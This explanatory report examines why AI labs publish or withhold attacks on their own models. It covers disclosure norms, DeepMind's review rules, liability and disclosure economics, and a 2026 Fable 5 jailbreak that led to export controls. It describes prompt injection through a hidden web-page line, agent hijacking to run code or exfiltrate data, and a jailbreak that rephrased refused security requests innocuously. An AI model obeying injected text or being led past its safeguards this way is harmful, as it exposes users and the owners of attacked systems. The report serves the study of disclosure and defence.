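# Why AI labs publish or withhold attacks on their own models, and how they report them

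## What an attack result is and where disclosure rules come from

Companies that build large AI models, usually called labs, have staff and invited outsiders look for inputs that make a model do what the lab has trained it to refuse. When an attempt works, the lab has an attack result, which consists of a description of the method, some evidence of the model's output, and usually a figure for how often the method worked. The lab then has to decide whom to tell. Software companies have faced much the same decision about security flaws for almost forty years, and AI labs have adopted most of their vocabulary, although the software rules only partly fit AI models.

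### The terms

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a model fail by choosing its inputs, its training data or the queries put to it. In one example from computer vision, small changes to the image of a stop sign led a model to classify it as a speed limit sign. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists this among well-known failures.

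A school might set up a language model as a homework tutor that explains methods but must never give finished answers. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the tutor that gets past this rule. Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, uses nearly the same definition. The jailbreak is narrow if it yields answers to only one type of fractions exercise, and universal if it yields finished answers in every subject. Much of the argument over whether a given result matters is about how broad the jailbreak is, and the severity scales that labs have begun to draft take this breadth into account.

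In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection the user is normally the victim of someone who has hidden instructions in material the model reads on the user's behalf. Suppose a pupil asks an AI tutor to summarise a web page about volcanoes, and the page contains a hidden line telling any AI system to recommend a certain brand of pencil. If the attack works, the summary ends by praising the pencil.

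Extraction attacks try to recover what a model contains. In training-data extraction, someone prompts the tutor until it reproduces an essay from its training data word for word. Model extraction targets the model's design or its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. A rival firm that worked out the tutor's size from its replies would have carried out a mild version of this. Someone who obtained all the weights could run the tutor without any of the school's filters.

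Safeguards are all the measures a lab uses to prevent misuse of a model. Anthropic lists safety training, access controls, monitoring after the fact, and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that check requests and replies and block the suspect ones. The tutor might have a classifier that checks each reply for a finished answer before the pupil sees it. Labs use several safeguards together because they do not expect any single one to stop every attack. After releasing the Claude model Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it suspects no model provider can currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks.

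Red-teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. For example, a school could pay six older pupils to spend a week before term trying to get its AI tutor to give answers it should withhold. The school might then publish the results in a system card, the document in which a lab reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards, usually at release. It could report that 3 of the pupils' 200 attempts succeeded, an attack success rate of 1.5 per cent. If it left out which subjects the successful attempts involved, or how many attempts each pupil had, a parent reading the card could not tell whether those details mattered.

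In all of these cases somebody attacks a model, but a model can also be the attacker. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as a web browser and act over many steps, can break into another organisation's computers. The injured party is then the owner of those computers, and the break-in can happen without anyone defeating a safeguard. Hijacked agents involve both kinds of attack. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who use injected instructions to make an agent run code of their choosing or send out data it can reach. This report counts such a hijacking as an attack result, because an outsider caused the failure by choosing what the model read. If an agent breaks into a system with no such prompting, the event is an incident, and it raises different questions about who owes what to whom.

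### Who can hear of a result

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. It treats disclosure as a loop in which the person who has found a flaw keeps asking "who else should I tell?" until the answer is "no one".

When an internal team at an AI lab finds an attack, management is the next to hear about it, because it can delay a release or pay for a fix. The affected companies, such as those that have built products on the model, come after that, followed by governments. Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) to notify "appropriate government counterparts" when it identifies significant jailbreaks. Other labs may need to know because the same method may work on their models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, announced an information-sharing agreement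 in March 2025, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*. The public hears last. A result can stop at any of these points, and it normally loses detail along the way, so the public may learn that a jailbreak existed while only the internal team ever sees the prompt.

### How software security arrived at deadlines

Some of the early history is known mainly from people's recollections. An update to flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*, a security blog post, relays one account that people traded flaws in secret for a long time before CERT existed, and that the Bugtraq mailing list started in 1993 because CERT was not handling disclosure very well. Bugtraq gave anyone with a flaw to report a place to publish it.

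Full disclosure means publishing everything about a flaw, often without warning the vendor. Supporters argue that public pressure makes vendors act and that users deserve to know what they are exposed to. However, attackers also learn of the flaw before it is fixed, and *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) calls the practice "a forcing function, but a blunt one". Under private disclosure, the vendor alone decides whether to publish the details. The same article blames vendors who ignored or hid reports for driving researchers to full disclosure. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the vendor first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay.

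In October 2000, CERT/CC set a deadline for this compromise. Hernan (2000), in *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, told Bugtraq readers that CERT/CC would from then on publish every flaw reported to it 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. The date could shift if a flaw was being actively exploited, posed an especially serious threat, or could be fixed only by changing an established standard. The trade press took this as a step towards the full-disclosure camp, though Route Fifty (2000) noted that the disclosures would be fuller but still not total. CERT/CC withheld exploits, the working code that turns a flaw into an attack, because in its experience releasing them would help few people compared with the number malicious users would harm. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* defended the length of the delay by saying that 45 days was already "a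 pretty tough deadline for a large organization to meet".

The 90-day convention comes mainly from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in other companies' software as well as Google's own. Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had let vendors set the timing for over a decade, and that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. Under the present rule, a vendor has 90 days to fix a flaw. If it ships a fix in that time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix. Otherwise, the team publishes them at the deadline, unless the vendor commits to finishing within a 14-day grace period. By July 2025, the team had counted 1,927 reports since it introduced the grace period in February 2015. Vendors had fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and 238 more within the grace period, and Project Zero published the remaining 60 with no patch available.

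Those are the team's own figures, and they probably overstate how well deadlines work in general, since Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over those without a deadline. Others still followed, and *Modes of Public Vulnerability Disclosure* describes 90 days as the baseline on which the industry has largely converged, although CERT/CC still uses 45 and the Zero Day Initiative, which also handles flaw reports, uses 120. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports a challenge to this convention from Himanshu Anand, a security researcher. He argues that the 90-day window rests on the assumption that the person who found a bug is probably the only one who has spotted it, and that this no longer holds because language models find flaws so quickly.

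Project Zero and CERT/CC never agreed on whether to publish exploits. Project Zero publishes proof-of-concept code, arguing that a typical example is only one part of a longer exploit chain and that an attacker would need to do substantial further work to use it.

### The academic habit

Researchers in adversarial machine learning, by contrast, have generally published an attack when the paper was ready, often as a preprint, with no fixed embargo and no central body to notify. The results are public, and anyone can reuse them. Vassilev and colleagues list public benchmarks for measuring how easily models can be jailbroken, and open-source tools that help developers look for the same weaknesses.

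Researchers have a scientific reason to publish attacks. A defence can be judged only by the attacks it has survived, and Vassilev and colleagues observe that new defences often appear very powerful until someone tries a type of attack the designers had not foreseen. If that attack goes unpublished, a false claim of safety goes uncorrected. Publishing also carried little risk as long as the attacks did little harm. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, judged that attacks on machine-learning systems were brittle, often failed, and were more useful as warnings than as weapons. They give the example of a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from image recognition, which could fail if a single video frame showed the launcher from a badly shaded angle.

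### Why model flaws fit the software pattern badly

A traditional software flaw is usually a programmer's mistake, which can be patched by changing the faulty lines. A model's behaviour comes from statistical patterns in its training data, so there is seldom a line to correct, and Lohn and Hoffman show that the alternatives worked poorly. In one competition to harden image classifiers against subtly altered pictures, the winning entry's accuracy fell from 79 to 62 per cent. It needed additional training on more than a billion images, and the same kinds of alteration still fooled it more than half the time. OpenAI once found a bug affecting GPT-3, its main language model at the time, but decided it was not critical enough to justify retraining at an estimated $4.6 million. Fixing one weakness can also create another. For example, a defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image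 may make it easier for them to make the model detect a tank that is not there.

This matters for disclosure because the software rules depend on a patch. The vendor prepares the patch during the embargo, and its release is the usual signal to publish. Lohn and Hoffman worried that unfixable flaws would stay secret. They point to the British government, which does not disclose flaws in software that is unsupported or "vulnerable-by-design", since fixing one flaw in such a product gains nothing. Read broadly, that reasoning would cover many AI models. Software security had faced this problem before, but rarely. The Spectre and Meltdown flaws in computer processors were slow to fix, and the fixes slowed the machines down. Project Zero extended that case to 216 days, one of ten exceptions in 2,103 reports. Lohn and Hoffman expected such difficulties to be routine with AI flaws. They advised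 disclosers to describe ways to reduce the risk and to inform users as well as vendors.

Labs now run their leading models behind classifiers, which they can retrain without retraining the model. When Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier within three weeks and reported that it blocked the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. That is the company's own figure, and it covers only the reported technique, not variants that somebody might try next. The loss of performance that Lohn and Hoffman described also remains, now in the form of false alarms, as the new classifier stopped more harmless requests during routine coding. Further work can reduce false alarms. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes updates after which the model's biology classifier blocks far fewer benign requests than at launch.

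People disagree about how far jailbreaks can be patched. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the MATS programme, and Gleave, who runs the safety organisation FAR.AI, say that companies can usually implement a fix once they know of a jailbreak, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. They are arguing against Google, which has said that fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Anthropic concedes that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. If a fix only reduces how often a jailbreak works, someone has to decide how large a reduction is enough to end an embargo that lasts until the fix.

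Responsibility for securing the large chatbots falls mainly on the labs, nearly the opposite of what Lohn and Hoffman predicted. They expected it to drift from vendors to users because many systems adapt to their owners, which would make flaws specific to each user. A deceptive image that unlocks one person's phone, for example, might do nothing to another's. But the large chatbots serve very many people from one shared model, which only the lab can change, so a jailbreak that works for one customer is likely to work for the rest. The prediction holds up better for models that people download and adapt, since a lab cannot change copies it no longer controls.

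The same flaw can also affect models from different companies, which Lohn and Hoffman did not discuss. A 2023 preprint by Zou, Wang, Kolter and Fredrikson, cited by Vassilev and colleagues, already had "universal and transferable" attacks in its title. Barton-Cooper and Gleave treat jailbreaks that work across vendors as a present problem, made worse by non-disclosure agreements that may forbid someone who reports a flaw to one vendor from warning another. In software, CERT/CC coordinates fixes among all the vendors a flaw affects, but AI has only the beginnings of a similar system.

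Lohn and Hoffman's advice on exploits has aged worst. They wanted disclosures to include more proof-of-concept attacks, because defenders would need them for testing and the attacks were of little practical use to anyone else. That was reasonable for attacks such as painting missile launchers to fool an AI system, but a jailbreak of a language model is often just text that anyone can try. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks too. They consider it unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak openly before the developer has blocked it. Some models are harder to jailbreak than others, enough that FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), ranks four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak each of them reliably. But Project Zero's case for publishing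 exploit code depends on attackers needing much more than the code, and a universal jailbreak can be most of what they need. CERT/CC's 2000 rule of publishing the flaw but withholding the exploit suits such jailbreaks better.

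## Reasons to publish and reasons to stay silent

CERT/CC withholds exploits because attackers could use them to do harm, and that reason applies to AI labs too. But a lab that has found an attack on its own model also has reasons to stay silent that have little to do with protecting the public. The result may make the model look worse than a competitor's, worry customers or regulators, or help somebody sue. Sometimes nobody decides against publication, and the paper waits for approvals until it no longer matters. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart, because the lab publishes nothing in any of them.

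### Danger to the public

Publishing a working jailbreak gives it to people who would never have found it themselves. People disagree about whether published attacks help attackers more than defenders overall, but hardly anyone argues for immediately releasing a universal jailbreak that still works.

This argument justifies less secrecy than a lab might want. Most of the danger comes from publishing the method, and sometimes the output it produced, rather than from disclosing that a jailbreak exists, how broad it was, or how long the lab took to respond. Knowing that a jailbreak exists does tell attackers that their efforts may succeed, but competent attackers probably assume this already. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that research by one of them found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four frontier models by combining simple techniques that were already public. If that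 is typical, silence about the existence of jailbreaks mainly keeps customers and legislators uninformed. Withholding a method would also only delay attackers, because someone else can combine the same public techniques.

### Google DeepMind's review rules

The best-documented case of a lab holding back research concerns Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher known for breaking other people's defences of machine-learning models, left it in March 2025 after seven years at Google. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder since he joined. He added that his publication record did not show this because he had published his papers only by forcing them through "regardless of what the rules say".

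He explained his disagreement with DeepMind's leadership with two beliefs about publication. The first is that research on security and flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn in little time and researchers have to learn from each other. The second is that papers should communicate scientific results to scientists, without the hype of a press release or "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". A lab could follow the first principle and still break the second by approving every paper but softening the findings. Readers would probably find that harder to notice than a missing paper.

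Carlini's account is one-sided and short on detail. He gave his Google colleagues the details but saw no compelling public interest in publishing them, so he names no blocked paper. He was also leaving for Anthropic, a competitor, though he qualified his praise of it. After more than twenty hours of talking to people there, he believed that Anthropic publishes safety research while keeping model training and product design private, but he admitted that he had received assurances others might not get, and he advised never trusting a company completely.

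On 1 April 2025, the Financial Times cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, meant to protect the company's edge, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for multiple approvals. DeepMind applied the embargo to strategically sensitive papers on generative AI to stop competitors from benefiting. Unlike the embargo in coordinated disclosure, its length did not depend on anyone fixing anything.

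Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back research in which Google's own models performed worse, as well as research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to the scientists cited in ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, researchers could not publish comparisons that put Gemini, Google's family of language models, in a bad light. The lab also blocked some papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems, including the one on flaws in ChatGPT, to avoid appearing "hostile".

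DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shares a great deal of research with academics. According to *Shifting Tides*, a blog summary of the story on joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind also said it publishes work on security flaws under a policy of responsible disclosure, another name for coordinated disclosure. Both accounts could be true, since a lab can routinely publish security papers and still block one whose target is awkward. But DeepMind had an obvious way to publish the ChatGPT paper under that policy, which was to tell OpenAI, wait for a fix and then release it. If DeepMind was worried about looking hostile, though, a fix would not have removed that worry.

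The newspaper's story relies on anonymous scientists, and nobody has said publicly how many papers the rules affected. The story matches Carlini's account, but the match would be weaker evidence if he or his close colleagues were among the sources.

Google does not seem to have publicly relaxed the rules since. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) described them in August 2026 without mentioning any change. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* describes AI companies in general keeping research private that they might once have shared. Also in August 2026, Google began moving the 90 people who assess its models' risks out of DeepMind and into Global Affairs, the division responsible for government relations and lobbying. *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026), a Russian report based on Quartz,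 quotes some of the team's worries about losing independence and access to the developers. Helen King, the vice-president who leads the team, said that publishing its results externally would remain important and that the company would support it.

Delay can suppress a result without anyone intending it, and so can a requirement for several approvals. Suppose four managers must approve a paper, and each would be blamed if it caused trouble but get no credit if it did good. If each approves nine papers in ten, independently of the others, only about 66 per cent get through, even though no manager is especially hostile to publication. Carlini writes that a company does not want anything, and that what matters is what its people want and "what the processes make easy or make hard".

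Six months is also twice Project Zero's 90-day deadline, and by then the lab may have replaced the model that the paper describes. Still, review can catch errors and dangerous detail, and a company is entitled to keep its trade secrets. The public accounts give no figures on whether unflattering papers are held longer than flattering ones.

### Rivals, customers and regulators

A lab that looks hard for attacks and reports them can look less safe than one that barely looks. Suppose one lab pays for 1,000 hours of red-teaming and reports three universal jailbreaks, while another pays for 50 hours and reports none. A customer in a hurry will prefer the second lab's model, although the figures give little reason to think it is safer. Labs understandably fear this comparison, and their motive is much the same as the reluctance to show Gemini in a bad light. The usual answer is that outsiders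 will compare the models anyway, as FAR.AI does in its leaderboard, so a silent lab mostly gives up the chance to explain its own figures. This argument applies only to attacks that outsiders have the resources to look for.

When a lab blocks a paper on a rival's flaws, the motive looks more like mutual restraint than fear of embarrassment, since the paper would have embarrassed the rival. A lab that publishes attacks on a competitor's model can expect the competitor to do the same. If the large labs all reason this way, the lack of published attacks on each other's models is very weak evidence that no such attacks exist.

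Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that developers like to boast that their models withstood outside red-teaming, so admitting that a universal jailbreak succeeded can hurt their reputation and sales. They add that labs grade the severity of jailbreak reports themselves, often against unpublished criteria. A lab can therefore acknowledge an attack but play it down by grading it as minor. Gleave, whose organisation tests models for many developers, says that in his experience they listen but dispute severity.

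Other people who know of a result may have their own reasons to keep quiet. Independent testers depend on the labs' voluntary cooperation for access to their models, and Ramakrishnan argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this gives them a powerful incentive not to jeopardise it. Employees may have signed contracts that restrict what they can say. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that in October 2026 some DeepMind researchers in Britain objected to a clause barring them from ever criticising Google. Google then told staff that it would not enforce the clause against people who leave. By 3 November it had dropped the post-employment part for new hires, but left existing contracts unchanged. British law already voids such a clause to the extent that it blocks a protected disclosure, such as one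 about a danger to health and safety. The dispute arose from Google's military work, not jailbreaks, but the same clause could have deterred anyone bound by it from saying publicly that the company had played down an attack.

The main reply to the argument that publishing hurts a lab's reputation is that hiding a flaw looks worse than the flaw itself once the concealment is discovered. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational harm from a lawsuit deters companies more than the money they may have to pay. That gives companies a reason not to hide a known result, but it might equally persuade them not to look for flaws.

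A government's reaction to a jailbreak can harm a lab far more than bad publicity would, as the suspension of Fable 5 showed in June 2026. Staying silent about its own results would not obviously have helped Anthropic, since the jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, but other labs might still conclude that they should keep jailbreaks quiet. In this case, at least, regulatory pressure increased disclosure. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the episode led Anthropic to open a more transparent reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks, because it now had a strong incentive to demonstrate a credible process.

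### The legal record

The liability argument is that companies might avoid investigating or documenting their models' risks for fear that the record would later "help plaintiffs establish negligence", as *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) warned. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and it would be the basis of most claims against AI developers under tort law, which lets people sue those who have injured them.

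Suppose a lab's red team reports in a memo that a jailbreak gets working malicious code out of a new model, and the lab releases the model without a fix. Somebody later uses the jailbreak to take down a hospital's computers, and the hospital sues. Courts often let a company off when an outsider's misuse of its product was unforeseeable, but the memo shows that the lab foresaw it. The memo also supports the claim that the model could have produced the code. And because it proves that the lab knew of the risk, the court could also award punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. Without the memo, the hospital would have to establish all of this with evidence from outside the company.

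The surest way for the lab to avoid having such a memo is to never run the test. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that makers of dangerous products have perverse incentives not to gather evidence of risk and, if they come across some, not to weigh it carefully, investigate further or disclose it. Liability may therefore lead a lab to avoid looking for problems so that it has no findings to hide.

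But the same record of testing can also be a lab's best defence. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, is suing OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot encouraged him and that the company had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly and that its published safety scorecard showed the model passing. In the cases of this kind that Ramakrishnan found, every developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that the harm was impossible to predict or prevent. It is hard to show that precautions were reasonable without records of testing.

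However, the scorecard in the Raine case recorded a pass. The reply therefore supports publishing passes and withholding failures at least as well as it supports openness. A stronger objection to the liability argument is that American courts can order a company to hand over internal documents. If the hospital sued, its lawyers could obtain the memo even if it had never been published, although publishing it might make a suit more likely. Fear of liability thus better explains why a lab would not run a test, or would not write down the results, than why it would withhold written results.

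There is little direct evidence that labs act on this fear. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, but retreated after a public backlash. Barton-Cooper and Gleave take this as proof that liability is a concern. It probably is, but the testimony does not show that anyone suppressed a result. They also suggest that liability may explain why labs ignore jailbreak reports. Barton-Cooper once emailed one to SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models, and received only an automated reply. They acknowledge that an understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered. Legal advice may affect papers in a more ordinary way, when a lawyer reviews a draft. Och (2026), of the law firm Hogan Lovells, advises companies in *Negligence & AI* to be careful how they talk about their commitment to AI best practices. Such advice could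 easily lead to the hedged prose in research papers that Carlini complained of.

van der Merwe and colleagues proposed several remedies. Legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, or specify that doing so counts as evidence of reasonable care. They could also impose strict liability for some risks, so that a company pays for the harm however careful it was. Ramakrishnan has since argued that strict liability would be a partial cure at most. Proof that a company knew of a danger would still raise punitive damages, and evidence that its model caused the harm would become even more costly to hold. He now wants a legal duty to investigate, with independent parties empowered to check the work, and he suggests extra damages for companies that failed to look for harms or disclose them. Other dangerous industries, he observes, have regulators who push manufacturers to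 test and disclose. He says that AI has no such regime, though he cites Californian and New York statutes that require safety protocols, so the contrast is less sharp than he makes it.

### What a lab gains by publishing

When a lab publishes an attack, other developers can test their own models against it. Most of the benefit goes to competitors and their users, so a purely self-interested lab would publish too little. Carlini argues that safety should not be a competitive advantage, because everyone needs to be safe and nobody yet knows how. Publishing is also partly in a lab's own interest, because the lab gets other people's defences in return and because a serious misuse of any company's model would probably bring stricter rules for all of them. Labs could get part of this benefit by sharing attacks privately through the Frontier Model Forum. But that would leave out academics and smaller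 developers, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave are still asking for public information on how much the labs use the forum for this.

Publishing failures also makes a lab's successes easier to believe. If every system card reports that the safeguards held, a reader cannot tell strong safeguards from weak tests. Even the leading labs, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, received only a C+ for risk assessment in the summer 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI developers. The institute associates that grade with "little external input". Meta received a D+ and SpaceXAI a D-.

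The argument that publishing helps labs recruit draws on DeepMind's recent difficulty hiring and keeping staff. According to figures Nolan reports from Zeki Data, which tracks technical staff, DeepMind accounted for 49 per cent of the people hired for research and advanced engineering in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but only 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. In the second quarter of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve such people worldwide for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired about two. One scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer". Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, noted that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and the company's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions.

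But the rules are only one of several plausible causes. Current and former staff told Nolan about cash-heavy offers from rivals, low morale, and the appeal of shares in companies that had not yet gone public. Anthropic took a quarter of those who left DeepMind in the past year, which fits Carlini's story, but Meta took 21 per cent, and the staff Nolan interviewed attributed Meta's appeal to money. OpenAI hired 5.7 people for each one it lost in 2025, and nobody in the article attributes that to its openness. Publication freedom probably matters a good deal to people like Carlini, who had funders interested in a new security non-profit and could choose where to work. There may be few such people, but they are the most likely to find serious attacks.

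A lab may also publish an attack because it expects someone else to. Suppose, for illustration, that a lab would lose 10 units of reputation by announcing a jailbreak, and 25 if an outsider later revealed both the jailbreak and the fact that the lab knew about it. Silence is then better for the lab's reputation only if the chance of exposure is below 40 per cent. A lab therefore has more reason to disclose an attack built from public techniques, which outsiders are likely to rediscover, than one that took its own staff months of privileged access to find. The public is least likely to learn from anyone else about attacks that need such access.

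Finally, publishing gives a lab some influence over standards. Anthropic worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a published framework for grading cyber jailbreaks, and a company that helps write such a scale has a say in which of its own future problems count as severe. This influence can also matter in court because, as van der Merwe and colleagues explain, judges and juries tend to treat a failure to follow industry standards as strong evidence of negligence. But publishing also carries a risk, since a lab that describes an excellent practice may have to live up to it. One remedy Ramakrishnan suggests would penalise companies in some catastrophes for omitting a precaution that a comparable developer had used.

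### What an audience can infer from silence

Economists have studied a simpler version of this decision. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows the quality of a product and can prove it to buyers for free. The seller may stay silent but cannot lie. They concluded that nearly every seller will reveal the quality, because buyers will take silence as a sign that it is low.

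AI labs can serve as an illustration, although neither economist had them in mind. Suppose each lab knows its model's robustness, a number from 0 (every attack works) to 1 (no attack works), with all values equally likely. Each lab wants the public to think its model is as robust as possible. If every lab stayed silent, the public would assume the average, 0.5, so any lab above 0.5 would do better by publishing. Once those labs publish, the silent ones lie between 0 and 0.5 and average 0.25. The labs above 0.25 then gain by publishing, which lowers the average of the rest to 0.125. This continues until only a lab at 0 has no reason to publish, so the public can assume that a silent lab's model has a robustness of 0.

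The argument holds only if the public knows that every lab has a result. Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in a 1985 paper. In his model, some managers have no information to disclose and cannot prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for them.

To see how many hide, suppose that a random half of the labs hold a result, and let *t* be the robustness at which a lab is indifferent between publishing and staying silent. The silent group then contains the labs without a result, which make up ½ of all labs and have an average robustness of ½. It also contains the labs hiding a result below *t*, which make up *t*/2 of all labs and have an average robustness of *t*/2. The average for the whole silent group is

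(½ × ½ + *t*/2 × *t*/2) ÷ (½ + *t*/2) = (1 + *t*²) ÷ (2 + 2*t*).

The public credits a lab exactly at *t* with *t* if it publishes and with the average for silent labs if it does not. Setting the two equal gives *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. Labs with results below 0.41 stay silent, and the public credits every silent lab with a robustness of 0.41. This greatly helps a lab whose result is 0.1 but hurts a lab that never ran the test and whose model would have scored 0.8.

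The same calculation works for other shares of labs holding a result:

| Labs that hold a result | Robustness below which they stay silent | Silent labs that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.49 | 5% |
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

As testing becomes more common, a smaller share of the labs with results hide them, but a lab's silence becomes more suspicious. This seems roughly right for the large labs. Outsiders know that these labs red-team their models, so releasing a new model with no safety results would look bad. But hardly anyone outside a lab knows whether its testers found a way past a particular classifier, so staying silent about that does the lab little harm.

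The illustration fails in several ways when applied to real labs. A lab cannot prove its model's robustness with a single number, because an attack success rate depends on the test. The lab usually chooses the test, and it may run several and report the most flattering result. In Dye's model, managers have or lack information by chance, whereas a lab decides whether to test, and the liability argument gives it a reason not to. If labs that expect bad results avoid testing, even labs with no results to report are worse than average, and the public should trust silence less than the table implies.

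Disclosure can also do harm, and Robert Verrecchia worked out in 1983 how this affects the decision to disclose. If every lab has a result but loses the equivalent of 0.1 on the robustness scale by publishing it, labs below 0.2 stay silent, because a lab at 0.2 ends up with 0.1 whether it publishes or not. For attack results, the harm might be a lawsuit or help to attackers. It probably rises with the severity of the attack, so the most serious results would be the most likely to stay hidden. Labs also face customers, courts and regulators at once, and a disclosure that reassures one of them may alarm another.

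### Telling caution from self-protection

What a lab withholds is often more informative than whether it withholds anything. Caution explains withholding a prompt or the dangerous text it produced. It seldom explains hiding that the attack existed, because a sentence such as "testers found one universal jailbreak, which we have since blocked" gives an attacker almost no help. There are exceptions, such as when a model has no working safeguard in some area and saying so before a fix may be enough to make people look for attacks. But a lab that cites public safety to avoid confirming even old attacks it has already fixed is misapplying the argument.

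A lab that stays silent out of caution should become more open once a fix reduces the danger. Anthropic's bug bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks without consent, "even resolved ones", according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, and OpenAI's non-disclosure terms cover all findings. Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with the company. One defence of the stricter terms is that weapons information is more dangerous and a blocked jailbreak may return in a slightly altered form. This would justify withholding prompts for a long time, but it does not explain why a researcher may never say, even in general terms, that a problem existed and was fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic's two programmes differ because of outside pressure rather than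 the severity of the risk. Caution also does not explain DeepMind's six-month embargo well, because its length was not tied to a fix.

A lab that withholds an attack from the public because it is worried about harm also has reason to tell people who can reduce that harm. A government may need to prepare for misuse, and a rival's model may have the same weakness. Such warnings are hard to explain as self-protection, because the government might restrict the lab's model and the rival might use the news to win customers. Non-disclosure terms that keep a researcher from warning a second affected company do suggest self-protection, since they protect the first company's reputation while leaving the second company's users exposed. The public rarely learns whether a lab has given private warnings, but the lab could say which governments and companies it had told, and when, without describing the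 attack.

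## The Claude Fable 5 suspension: what one jailbreak report cost

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went only to vetted organisations to find and repair flaws in their own software. On 12 June, after learning that researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, the US government placed both versions under export controls, and Anthropic switched them off for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, describe the controls as the first time the US government had stepped in explicitly to limit the release of a frontier model.

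### The report and the order

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models through its cloud service. Amazon researchers were testing Fable 5 in the week of the launch. Most of what the public knows about their paper comes from Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, whom Anthropic asked to review it. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers asked several Claude models to check for security problems in open-source code with known flaws and in new code where they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they asked for similar work in more innocent terms. They then turned its answers into test scripts through several manual steps. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi explains the worry that an attacker could learn about flaws in other people's software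 in the same indirect way.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) quotes an official as saying that officials spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source remembered less warning, saying the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and would say only that there was a "national security threat". The formal letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

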